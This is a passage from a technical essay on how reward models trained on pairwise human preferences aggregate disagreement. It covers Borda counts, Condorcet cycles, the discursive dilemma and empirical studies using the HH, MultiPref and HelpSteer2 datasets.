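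The theorem requires unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing every pair of replies, and a model that can give each reply any score, regardless of the scores it gives the others. Halpern and colleagues relax the condition on pairs. If developers draw replies from some other distribution, the theorem still holds, but with the win rate measured against replies drawn from that distribution. There must also be a set of finite scores that minimises the loss. If one reply always beats every other, its score grows without end, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores.

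Real reward models are far from meeting these conditions. According to Sun and colleagues, developers typically have only N/2 comparisons for N replies, because each reply appears in just one. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. They contrast the developers' data with a public leaderboard that has 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, more than 26,000 for each chatbot. A reward model can be trained on only N/2 comparisons because it computes scores from features of the text, so a choice about one reply also shifts the scores of similar replies. Any averaging of people's judgments must therefore happen across similar replies to similar prompts. The theorem describes the result the loss favours, but a particular network may have learned something else.

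Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem in a simulation where the alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, the utility of each number was the number itself. From 0.8 up, it was either double the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from average utility. For example, the number 0.9 has an average utility of 0.9 but a Borda count of only 0.5, the same as the number 0.4.

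### A father's tax fraud

A daughter discovers that her father has been cheating on his taxes and asks a chatbot what to do. Suppose there are four possible replies:

- A: report him.
- B: keep silent.
- C: urge him to confess.
- D: give no advice.

Of the annotators, 51 per cent put the law first and rank the replies A, C, D, B. They would rather the chatbot gave no advice than told her to keep quiet. The other 49 per cent put family first and rank the replies B, C, D, A. The table shows how often the reply in each row beats the reply in each column.

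| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: report him | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| B: keep silent | 0.49 | – | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| C: urge him to confess | 0.49 | 0.51 | – | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| D: give no advice | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.00 | – | 0.33 |

C gets the highest score, even though it is nobody's first choice and a majority prefers A to every other reply. Minimising the loss gives scores of about 0.53 for C, 0.03 for A, −0.03 for B and −0.53 for D. With these scores, the model predicts that 62 per cent of annotators prefer C to A, although only 49 per cent do, and that 74 per cent prefer C to D, whereas all of them do.

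More data would not correct these predictions, because no set of scores fits the table. C always beats D, which would require an infinite gap between their scores, but A is nearly level with both. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) studies this kind of problem without assuming that the given distribution of comparisons follows the Bradley–Terry model.

C would still win if the vote were less close, because its average is two thirds however the camps divide. Once one camp exceeds two thirds of the annotators, the scores follow that camp's ranking from top to bottom. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) proves in general that the scores follow one group's ranking completely once its share of the data is large enough. The tighter of the paper's two bounds gives exactly two thirds here.

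Cleaning the data can have the same effect when the larger camp has only 51 per cent of the annotators. Halpern and colleagues note that if developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, replies rank by the number of pairs they win. A wins three pairs, C two, D one and B none, which matches the larger camp's ranking and leaves out the view of the other 49 per cent.

### Is C a consensus?

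There is a good case for C. Both camps rank it second, and both prefer it to giving the daughter no advice. People who put the law first can accept it because the father would end up paying what he owes, and people who put family first can because the daughter doesn't betray him. This is an overlapping consensus in the looser sense of agreement on a conclusion for different reasons. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring replies that many people find acceptable over replies that a narrow majority loves and the rest detest. They also mention the classic criticism that such a rule gives bland replies an advantage.

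But if we remove D, the averages become 0.51 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.49 for B, so A wins even though no annotator has changed her mind about A, B or C.

One could answer that D supplied real information. Its place in the rankings shows that each camp considers the other's favourite worse than no advice, and considers C better than no advice. That would be a sensible reason to choose C, if the loss treated D as a baseline. However, the loss treats D as just another reply. A clumsily worded copy of C, which both camps rank just below the original, would raise C's average by exactly as much and tell us nothing about either camp's view of A or B. Worse copies of the other replies help those replies in the same way:

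| Fourth reply in the sample | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | A |
| D, or a worse copy of C | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.67 | C |
| A worse copy of A | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.50 | A |
| A worse copy of B | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.50 | B |

B loses to both A and C by majority vote, but it wins if the sample happens to contain a worse version of B. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda rule has this weakness. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that Bradley–Terry training has it too.

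Human elections rarely have this problem on a large scale because near-identical candidates seldom stand, but language models readily produce many versions of one answer. Zhang and colleagues found little variation in the values expressed by the replies they sampled. It also takes few extra replies to change the result. If A, B and C are equally common in the sample, D needs to make up only about 1.3 per cent of it for C to overtake A.

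C is a real compromise because both camps rank it second among A, B and C, whatever else is in the sample. But its win over A is an artefact to the extent that it depends on the fourth reply. So giving a conciliatory reply the highest score isn't enough to show that a reward model learned a consensus. One would also need to check whether the reply still scores highest when the sample changes.

The Borda rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their views, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If everyone in the larger camp claimed to prefer D to C, A would win with 0.51, and C and D would each have about 0.50. A single annotator among thousands could change the result very little this way, and would have to know which replies were in the sample, but a campaign group that supplied many annotators could change it more.

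### Why strength of feeling drops out

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. A minority need that information to afford college. Telling everyone about the grant has the higher average utility, but each comparison records only which reply an annotator preferred, not how strongly. Since most comparisons go against mentioning the grant, the reward model learns to give replies that mention it a lower score.

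Rankings do preserve something that resembles intensity. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count replaces each person's utility for a reply with its percentile among all the replies on offer, then averages the percentiles. Two replies are far apart if someone ranks twenty others between them, and close together if she ranks none between them, even if she regards one as decent and the other as monstrous. The distance depends on which replies are in the sample, which is another reason C's lead over A could change so easily.

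A reply can lose even if it has the highest average utility and a majority prefers it to each of the others. In another of their examples, the first reply has a utility of 10 for 60 per cent of people and 0 for the rest, the second has a utility of 3 for 90 per cent and 1 for the rest, and the third has a utility of 2 for everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and 60 per cent of people prefer the first reply to either of the others. But the second reply has the highest Borda count, 0.60 against 0.57 for the first.

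Even a better algorithm could not, in general, recover average utility from the same comparisons. An example with two replies, a and b, and two equal groups of people proves this. Suppose a has utility 0 for everyone. In the first case, b has utility 3 for one group and −1 for the other, so its average is 1 and it is better than a. In the second case, b has utility 1 for one group and −3 for the other, so its average is −1 and it is worse than a. Annotators split evenly in both cases, so an algorithm given only their choices must return the same answer in both and will be wrong in one of them.

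The order of the scores matches average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every reply, regardless of its content. Careless mistakes may roughly meet this condition, but disagreement between moral camps does not, because someone who puts family first will mark down every reply that tells the daughter to report.

Inconsistent choices can even provide some information about how strongly people prefer one reply to another. For example, people might choose a slightly better reply 55 per cent of the time and a much better one 95 per cent of the time. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang for annotators who choose in this probabilistic way. When each annotator contributes one comparison, every rule for combining the comparisons can miss the best achievable average utility by a factor that grows as annotators choose the reply they prefer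 more consistently. People with firm moral convictions presumably choose more consistently than people comparing two summaries, so win rates would provide less information about strength of preference on moral questions.

It isn't obvious that a shared morality should maximise average utility. A Kantian would reject the idea, and MacIntyre calls utility a moral fiction. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The result matters here mainly because it rules out defending the scores as a measure of how much good each reply would do for the annotators taken together.

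### Voting cycles

Combining consistent rankings can produce an inconsistent majority. Suppose three equal groups of annotators consider the daughter's question, with D left out. The first group ranks reporting first, then urging the father to confess, then silence. The second ranks urging first, then silence, then reporting. The third thinks a warning would only give the father time to destroy the records, and ranks silence first, then reporting, then urging. Two thirds of the annotators then prefer reporting to urging, two thirds prefer urging to silence, and two thirds prefer silence to reporting. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

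This comes close to what Donagan said about the bricoleur's materials. Each group has an order it can defend, but the combined majority does not. The reward model's scores do not reveal this problem. Each reply wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, which averages to one half, so all three receive the same score. The model therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although every pair has a two-thirds majority. Its average loss is 0.69 per comparison, while predicting the actual splits would lower it to 0.64. The training procedure cannot distinguish this excess from ordinary noise.

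The tie also depends on how common each reply is in the sample. If silent replies are twice as common as each of the others, urging the father to confess ranks first, because it is the reply that beats silence.

A model that gives each reply a single score can't reproduce the cycle, whatever its data contain. If a scores higher than b and b scores higher than c, a must score higher than c. A check for circular preferences among replies to one prompt would therefore never find any, and because the arithmetic guarantees this result, it doesn't count as passing the consistency test. In the tax example too, someone could sincerely hold the learned order C, A, B, D. Any incoherence in the combined verdicts has to appear between prompts, where one standard would explain the scores for the father's fraud and a different one would explain the scores for a similar case.

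### What everyone prefers

The theorem also provides the strongest formal argument that training preserves a consensus. Suppose every annotator prefers a to b. Because each annotator's ranking is transitive, anyone who prefers b to a third reply c also prefers a to c. So a beats c at least as often as b beats c, and a always beats b. Therefore a has a higher Borda count than b and, under the theorem's conditions, a higher score. Lin and Brown prove this, and Halpern and colleagues point out that every standard voting rule has the same property.

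In the tax example, everyone prefers C to D. Unlike C's lead over A, its lead over D survives any change in the sample that keeps both replies. Training preserves a verdict shared by two camps with different principles, as one would hope for something like Stout's platitudes.

Lin and Brown proved that when annotators have different goals but all want to avoid the same dangers, the learned scores put every safe action above every unsafe one, provided that the shared penalty for an unsafe step outweighs anything an annotator could gain by pursuing her own goals. They then trained a reward model on two simulated control tasks, in which the majority supplied ten times as much data as the others. In one task, the majority wanted a simulated agent to keep its speed near zero and the minority wanted it to move fast, but everyone wanted it to stay out of forbidden areas. The model scored safe behaviour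 above unsafe behaviour, as the theorem predicts, and scored the majority's preferred behaviour well above the minority's. Because the preferences were simulated and concerned movement, the experiment illustrates the theorem but provides little evidence about moral judgment.

Complete unanimity is rare, and annotators misclick. If everyone misclicks at the same rate on all pairs, the win rates all move towards one half and the order stays the same. Sincere dissent can distort the result more. For a sample of n replies, Lin and Brown's bounds protect a nearly unanimous preference only if fewer than 1/n of the annotators dissent. The limit is a quarter of annotators for four replies and one in a thousand for a thousand replies. This is a worst case, in which the dissenters rank the two replies at opposite extremes while everyone else ranks them next to each other. Halpern and colleagues also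 report that a model can fail to preserve even a unanimous preference when it must compute its scores from shared features, as real reward models do.

The condition on the penalty limits how much of a shared morality the guarantee covers. Both camps in the tax example may believe that fraud is wrong and that children owe their parents loyalty, but they weigh these beliefs differently and so disagree about whether to report the fraud. The guarantee covers verdicts that everyone shares, but it covers a shared principle only if everyone lets that principle override every other consideration, and hardly anyone treats honesty about taxes that way.

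## Whether the combined verdicts fit together across cases

A man promised to lend his sister the money to keep her shop open. Their parents had pressed him to agree, and the loan would now take most of his savings, so he has broken the promise. Three annotators, Ana, Ben and Cleo, judge whether he made the promise freely, whether a freely made promise binds someone at this cost, and whether he was wrong to break it. All three agree that he was wrong if and only if the answers to the first two questions are both yes.

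| | Freely made? | Binds at this cost? | Wrong to break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the rule that all three accept. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In section 1's example of abortion after rape, someone could find a principle behind two verdicts that looked like a compromise. No principle that keeps the shared rule can justify the majority's answers here, because the rule excludes the combination yes, yes, no. The contradiction also can't come from MacIntyre's fragments within a single person, since no one in the table holds any.

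Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. Their result covers any procedure that accepts every combination of consistent individual judgments, gives each person the same say, and settles every question by the same rule, using only people's answers to that question. If the questions are logically connected in the way these three are, some combination of judgments will make the procedure return answers that are incomplete or don't fit together.

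### The promise as training data

Suppose a developer turns the three questions into three prompts with two replies each, and a large pool of annotators is split equally among the three outlooks. If the reward model can give every reply any score, the reply that most annotators prefer on each prompt scores higher by the logarithm of 2, or 0.69. The model scores "he promised freely" above "he did not", "it binds" above "it does not", and "he was not wrong" above "he was wrong". The loss adds up the prompts separately, with no term connecting them, and this separate treatment is the condition in List and Pettit's theorem that leads to the inconsistency.

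The model correctly predicts that two thirds of annotators will choose each winning reply, so checking its fit to the data would not reveal the contradiction. The scores are accurate as forecasts of what annotators will say, and become contradictory only when a developer treats the higher-scoring reply as the one a chatbot should give.

How contradictory the chatbot becomes depends on how strongly the developer trains it on the scores. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies a reply's original probability by exp(βr), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly scores affect the result, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either reply before training, it gives all three majority answers in about 30 per cent of sets of three conversations when β is 1, and in about 91 per cent when β is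 5.

Putting all three questions in one prompt would let an annotator see the contradiction, but the contradictory reply loses only if annotators penalise it for not making sense, as one would hope they do. If each annotator simply counts the answers she agrees with, the contradictory reply matches her on two questions out of three, while each of the other two annotators' sets of answers matches her on only one. Two of the three annotators therefore prefer the contradictory reply to any consistent one.

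A committee can avoid the inconsistency in two obvious ways. Its members can vote on the first two questions and deduce the answer to the third, which condemns the man even though most of them think he did nothing wrong. Or they can vote only on whether he did wrong and leave the reasons undecided. Either way, they decide which judgments to give up, whereas a developer who fits a model to the pooled choices never makes that decision.

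### How a label on one case changes the score of another

A real reward model can't fit each reply's score separately, because it computes every score with the same parameters. It turns a prompt and reply into a long list of numbers, called features, and computes the score from them. In the simplest version, called a linear reward model, the score is a weighted sum of the features, and training adjusts only the weights.

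When an annotator chooses one reply over another, a training step moves the weights in the direction of the difference between the two replies' features. The same step widens the score gap in any other comparison whose feature difference points the same way, narrows it if the difference points the opposite way, and leaves it unchanged if the two differences are at right angles. A label on the brother's promise can therefore affect the score of a reply about a broken lease that no annotator has read.

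Sharing parameters violates a condition of List and Pettit's theorem, because the scores on one question depend on choices about others. This dependence might make the verdicts more coherent than the majority's.

It can in a simple case. Suppose the features happen to be arranged so that the step from "not wrong" to "wrong" equals the step from "not free" to "free" plus the step from "does not bind" to "binds". The score gap on the last question must then be the sum of the gaps on the other two, and the model can no longer favour yes, yes, no. The usual loss gives these results:

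| Share of annotators who answer like Ana, Ben and Cleo | Majority | Free scores | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | Yes, yes, no | Yes, yes, no | Tied on all three |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | Yes, yes, no | Yes, yes, no | Yes, yes, yes |
| 30%, 35%, 35% | Yes, yes, no | Yes, yes, no | No, no, no |

The contradiction is gone in every row. But in the last row the model denies that the man promised freely and denies that such a promise binds, although 65 per cent of annotators affirm each. This set of answers is consistent, but no annotator gave it, and the model produces it only because fitting the three conflicting majorities with two small negative numbers gave the lowest loss. So a reward model could do well on consistency without learning anything its annotators would recognise as a shared morality, and a good result on the consistency test needs support from the acceptance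 test.

A reward model resembles the children who regularise a pidgin, since in both cases the learner's limits produce the regularity. Whether the model's regularity is the right one depends on which cases its features represent as similar. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stressed that like cases should be treated alike, but he also recognised that this maxim is empty until someone says which similarities matter. A network may represent two replies as similar because both excuse a broken promise, or because both open with an apology. There seems to be no published test of whether shared parameters make a reward model treat morally similar cases alike more often than its annotators do.

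### A unanimous preference reversed

Sharing can also do harm. Under the Borda theorem's conditions, a reply that every annotator prefers gets the higher score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this guarantee fails for linear reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss or nearly any other convex loss a developer might use, even if every annotator ranks every reply without error.

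Their construction uses six replies with two features each. To give it a moral reading, let one feature be how firmly a reply tells the brother to keep his promise, and the other how much attention it pays to his sister's situation. Of the annotators, 60 per cent care mostly about the sister and a little about firmness, so that a reply's value to them is 0.5 times its firmness plus 2 times its attention. The other 40 per cent only want the reply to be less firm. (The majority's weights differ from those printed in the proof, where Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a correctable slip.)

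| Reply | Firmness | Attention to sister | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3.00 | −2.0 | 0.53 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 | 2.95 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2.50 | −1.0 | 0.31 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 | 2.45 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers C′ to C, and the model scores C′ lower.

The two camps disagree about the other 14 pairs, and those pairs account for most of the loss. A and B are equal in attention to the sister, so only firmness can account for the majority's preference for A. A weight on firmness large enough to do that also accounts for most of the gap between B and C, so the fitted weights are about 0.22 for firmness and only 0.09 for attention. More weight on attention would rank C and C′ correctly, but it would also widen the gaps between the B replies and the C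 replies, which 40 per cent of annotators dispute. Because C and C′ are so alike, ranking them the wrong way round adds almost nothing to the loss.

The larger camp prefers C′ because it pays more attention to the sister, and the smaller camp prefers it because it is less firm. Their agreement is therefore an overlapping consensus in the looser sense, which is the kind a moral creole would need, and the construction undermines it. A gap of 0.02 is tiny, but Halpern and colleagues point out that strong training on the scores can turn a small gap into a large difference in what a chatbot writes.

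Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the model's weights. Disputed comparisons penalise large score gaps, which keeps the weights small. The comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences in features then have the most influence over how the model distributes its limited weight. Hollender and Kraiczy also treat written principles as the voters, in which case a reply could be both less helpful and more toxic than its rival and still get the higher score.

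### How far the failure extends

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. They hold the features fixed, but developers often train the features along with the final layer. A network that can change its features might separate C from C′ in some other way.

Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to models closer to real networks. They proved that unanimity can fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, and when it comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided the parameters are bounded. In both cases, three annotators are enough for it to fail. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the type of network behind language models.

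These theorems prove that every network of the given kind fails on some set of replies, but not that a large network will fail on an ordinary set. The sets constructed in the proofs also grow with the model. The polynomial proof needs d(d + 1) + 2 carefully placed replies for degree d, which is 112 for degree 10. More capacity therefore makes an accidental failure less likely, but it doesn't help with Condorcet cycles. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out that no single score can fit these cycles, even when the features keep every reply distinct.

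Nasipuri and colleagues made a rare measurement of how often a fitted model reverses majority preferences. In the dataset they used, each person in a group of five ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic the group was discussing. They turned the statements into features with a small ready-made network, kept the features fixed, and fitted a linear model to 500 topics at a time with the usual loss. The linear model reversed 2.24 per cent of the preferences that all five people shared and 22.71 per cent of those that a majority but not everyone held.

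The rate for unanimous preferences is low, and some of that unanimity is probably chance, since five people choosing at random would agree on one pair in 16. But the model was fitted to these pairs and might do worse on new ones. Most of the reversals are not due to the features, because a method that Nasipuri and colleagues designed to respect agreement used the same features and reversed only 0.44 per cent of unanimous preferences and 1.72 per cent of the others. A linear score could therefore keep nearly all the shared verdicts, but training with the usual loss did not produce one.

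The choice of training comparisons also matters. Hollender and Kraiczy show that a linear model preserves unanimity, even on comparisons it has never seen, if the training pairs differ in every possible direction equally often and by equal amounts. Covering all directions equally is not enough if the amounts vary. Replies sampled from language models express a narrow range of values, so ordinary preference data are probably far from meeting these conditions.

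### Which principle wins

Quirk said that people who share only platitudes can't settle disputes without middle-level principles. The second question about the brother asks for such a principle, namely whether a free promise binds at a certain cost. In the majority's answers, the principle and the verdict conflict. To test whether a trained reward model has learned such principles, we would need related cases that differ in one morally relevant respect. The closest thing to such a test is a study of how annotators and models rank broad principles that conflict.

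In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) took 21 principles, ranging from "be helpful" to "reject cruelty", from Collective Constitutional AI, an attempt to draw a chatbot's principles from the public. For each pair of replies in two preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which reply fitted each principle better, with "neither" as an option. At least two principles favoured different replies in 15 to 20 per cent of the pairs. In the rest, the principles either agreed or favoured neither reply.

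The conflicts show which principles annotators prioritise. If "reject cruelty" favours one reply and "be helpful" the other, the principle that favours the chosen reply gets a win. Buyl and colleagues computed each principle's win rate against every other, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to principles instead of replies, which gave each principle a single priority score. To compare two annotators, or an annotator and a model, they calculated the share of principle pairs that the two ranked in opposite orders, from 0 per cent for identical rankings to 100 per cent for fully reversed ones.

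In HH, the human choices gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, and low priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech. No principle always won. The reward models came fairly close to these priorities:

| Reward model | HH | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, trained on the dataset | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on the dataset | 20.5% | 16.1% |
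| Most downloaded model for the dataset | 28.4% | 36.3% |

With 21 principles there are 210 pairs, so 14.3 per cent means that the model reversed about 30 of them. The standard errors are around 4 to 6 points, so the two purpose-trained models are hard to tell apart. For comparison, the PKU-SafeRLHF annotators also said which reply was more helpful and which was safer. The priorities behind their overall labels differed from those behind their helpfulness labels by 25.6 per cent and from those behind their safety labels by 32.1 per cent. The purpose-trained models were closer to the overall labels than either of these. The most downloaded models were also trained on other data, which probably explains some of their difference from the overall labels.

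The study's results also suggest that training may make verdicts more regular. When the principles that took a side all favoured the same reply, HH's annotators chose the other one 28.9 per cent of the time, compared with 21.8 and 22.9 per cent for the two purpose-trained reward models. Some improvement is to be expected, because a network that has to fit many choices with shared parameters can't reproduce every stray choice. On PKU-SafeRLHF the improvement was about one percentage point, close to the margin of error.

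Buyl and colleagues call choices against such a consensus arbitrary, but the consensus is GPT-4o's reading of 21 principles. An annotator may have read a principle differently or followed one that wasn't on the list. The reward models may agree with GPT-4o more often than the annotators do because they too began as language models trained on similar text, in which case the added regularity would not have come from the annotators.

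These priorities did not carry over into chat models in the same study. Buyl and colleagues used the reward models to train versions of Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B, then asked each to choose between the replies. On HH, Llama's order of principles differed from the annotators' by 69.0 per cent before this training and 71.2 per cent after it. Both versions chose against the principles' consensus about two thirds of the time, so they may have been bad at comparing replies.

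The reward models' results show that a model can learn roughly how much weight its annotators' choices give to each principle, but not that those annotators share a morality. HH doesn't record who made which choice, so the "human" priorities describe a pool of 115 people and may not match those of any one person in it. A reward model that had learned an incoherent average of their standards could match the pool's priorities as well as one that had combined those standards into a coherent moral language. Because each principle gets a single priority number, the results also wouldn't reveal a cycle, in which each principle outweighs the next and the last outweighs the first.

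A ranking of principles is also not what Quirk asked for. Suppose helpfulness beats privacy in 70 per cent of conflicts. Annotators might all follow a rule such as "help, unless the information could expose someone to violence", with 30 per cent of the conflicts falling under the exception. That rule would be a shared middle-level principle. But the win rate would be the same if 70 per cent of annotators always put helpfulness first and the rest always put privacy first. Telling these two possibilities apart would take win rates for each kind of case and each annotator, and HH's records only allow a breakdown by kind of case.

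## How reward models score cases on which annotators disagree

To find out how a trained reward model treats a disputed case, researchers need pairs of replies that several people have judged, with each person's judgment on record. HH has a single label for each comparison, and public datasets that collected more labels usually kept only an aggregate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual labels for two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They then compared how reward models scored the pairs people agreed on with how they scored the pairs that divided people. (The first author is not the Zhang of the Community Alignment study.)

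### What the annotators disagreed about

Four people judged each of the roughly 10,000 pairs of replies in MultiPref, either calling a tie or saying that one reply was slightly or significantly better. For the roughly 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They counted a pair as split if people preferred different replies and at least one person's preference was significant, which was true of 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent of those in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's creators had left the pairs with high disagreement out of their original release.

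Zhang and colleagues read a random sample of 100 split pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Vague prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
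| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

The columns add up to about 160 per cent because a split can have several causes. When three of the researchers independently sorted another 50 pairs from each dataset, they reached a kappa of just under 0.6.

Moral disagreement has no category of its own, and the closest is refusal for safety reasons. In one MultiPref example, a user asks for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, and one reply rejects the idea while the other lists some methods. Annotators could well disagree about these replies because their moral standards differ. Such refusals contributed to 16 per cent of the disagreements in MultiPref, or about 6 per cent of all its pairs, and to none of those in HelpSteer2. Where both replies refused, annotators may have reacted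 to tone as often as to principle. Most other disagreements concerned style or prompts that annotators understood differently. For example, when a prompt asked chatbots to pretend to be a database server, one described itself as a server and another displayed a command prompt.

The results on scores therefore come mostly from disagreements that aren't moral. They still matter here because preference data record moral disagreements in the same way as disagreements over length, with some annotators choosing one reply and some the other.

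### The size of the score gap

For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on the majority's choices and another on every annotator's choice. Both started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested the models on held-out pairs, 500 from each dataset according to the paper's text, although its results list 576 for HelpSteer2. For each pair, they used the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the predicted chance that an annotator would choose the reply the model scored higher.

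| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejects the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most people call a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| People split | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| People split, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

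The models gave nearly the same score gap to pairs that split annotators as to pairs they agreed on. This is expected with majority labels, which remove the dissent before training. Training on every label keeps the dissent, but it lowered the predictions for all kinds of pairs by similar amounts. The loss is lowest when predictions match the actual shares of annotators choosing each option, so a model that could recognise divisive pairs would predict close to 100 per cent for unanimous choices, 75 per cent for three-to-one splits and 50 per cent for even ones. The model's prediction of 66 per cent was fairly close for a pair that split three to one, but it predicted much the same when nobody dissented.

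The models gave smaller score gaps to pairs that annotators agreed were about equal in quality, but their scores don't reflect whether annotators disagree about which reply is better. One likely reason is that the replies in divisive pairs tend to be very different from each other. In one example, about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one reply had 356 words and the other 53. A model that has learned that annotators usually like detail will give that pair a large gap, even if half of them wanted a short answer.

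Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the gap identifies strongly split pairs. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen strongly split pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair that isn't strongly split. Guessing gives 0.50. The models trained on all labels scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2. Two larger public reward models, Skywork with 27 billion parameters and Nemotron with 70 billion, scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref, so size alone didn't solve the problem. All of these models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to reward models in use now.

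### Two standards in one dataset

HH can't show how people split on a single pair, but annotators were told to judge about half of its comparisons by helpfulness and the rest by harmlessness. Pooling the halves turns the standard into hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They tested all three on pairs of replies, one harmful and one safe, to requests designed to draw harmful content out of a chatbot. They also measured how often each model agreed with annotators about which of two replies to a harmless request was more helpful.

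| Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model did better than a plain mixture of the other two models would have, although its 25.1 per cent is close to their midpoint of 28 per cent and looks like an average of two standards. Suppose a developer tossed a weighted coin for each pair to decide which of the single-standard models judges it. To match the combined model's 68.2 per cent on helpfulness, the coin would have to pick the helpful model about 81 per cent of the time. The harmful reply would then win about 43 per cent of the test pairs, so the combined model must have learned something about which standard applies where.

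The requests gave the combined model clues about which standard applied, because the harmlessness comparisons concern harmful requests. A model that had fully learned the consistent rule "help, unless the request is harmful" could have matched the better single-standard model on each measure, but the combined model learned it only in part. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the failures to the averaging that their Borda theorem describes, in which a harmful reply's high helpfulness can outweigh its harmfulness.

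The standards of different moral camps would probably be harder to combine than these two instructions. When a daughter asks what to do about her father's tax fraud, nothing in her question shows whether the annotator who judged the replies puts the law or the family first. A network can't learn when to apply each camp's standard if both camps judge the same questions.

### Predicting a spread of scores

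Siththaranjan and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a range. In distributional preference learning, the network outputs a distribution of possible scores for each reply, meant to represent how the reply's value varies with hidden context. In one version, this is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In another, the network assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced scores. Training makes it more likely that a score drawn at random from the chosen reply's distribution is higher than one drawn from the rejected reply's. With bell curves, that probability is

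P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

A reply's spread can be inferred from its results against several rivals, though not from a single pair. A good reply with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 beats a mediocre reply with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation 99.8 per cent of the time. If the rival also has a mean of 0 but a standard deviation of 3, because some people love it and others hate it, the good reply wins only 74 per cent of the time. A divisive reply therefore beats some very good rivals and loses to some poor ones. As with ordinary scores, the network has to learn this pattern across similar replies.

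The method also yields a summary of how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset:

r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average of σ²).

The r² value is the share of the variation in scores that depends on the replies themselves, and the rest comes from hidden context. The bell-curve version had an r² of 0.89 on the helpful half of the data, 0.77 on the harmless half and 0.53 on both together. The other version had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions had their lowest r² on the mixed data, although neither was given information about which standard each comparison followed.

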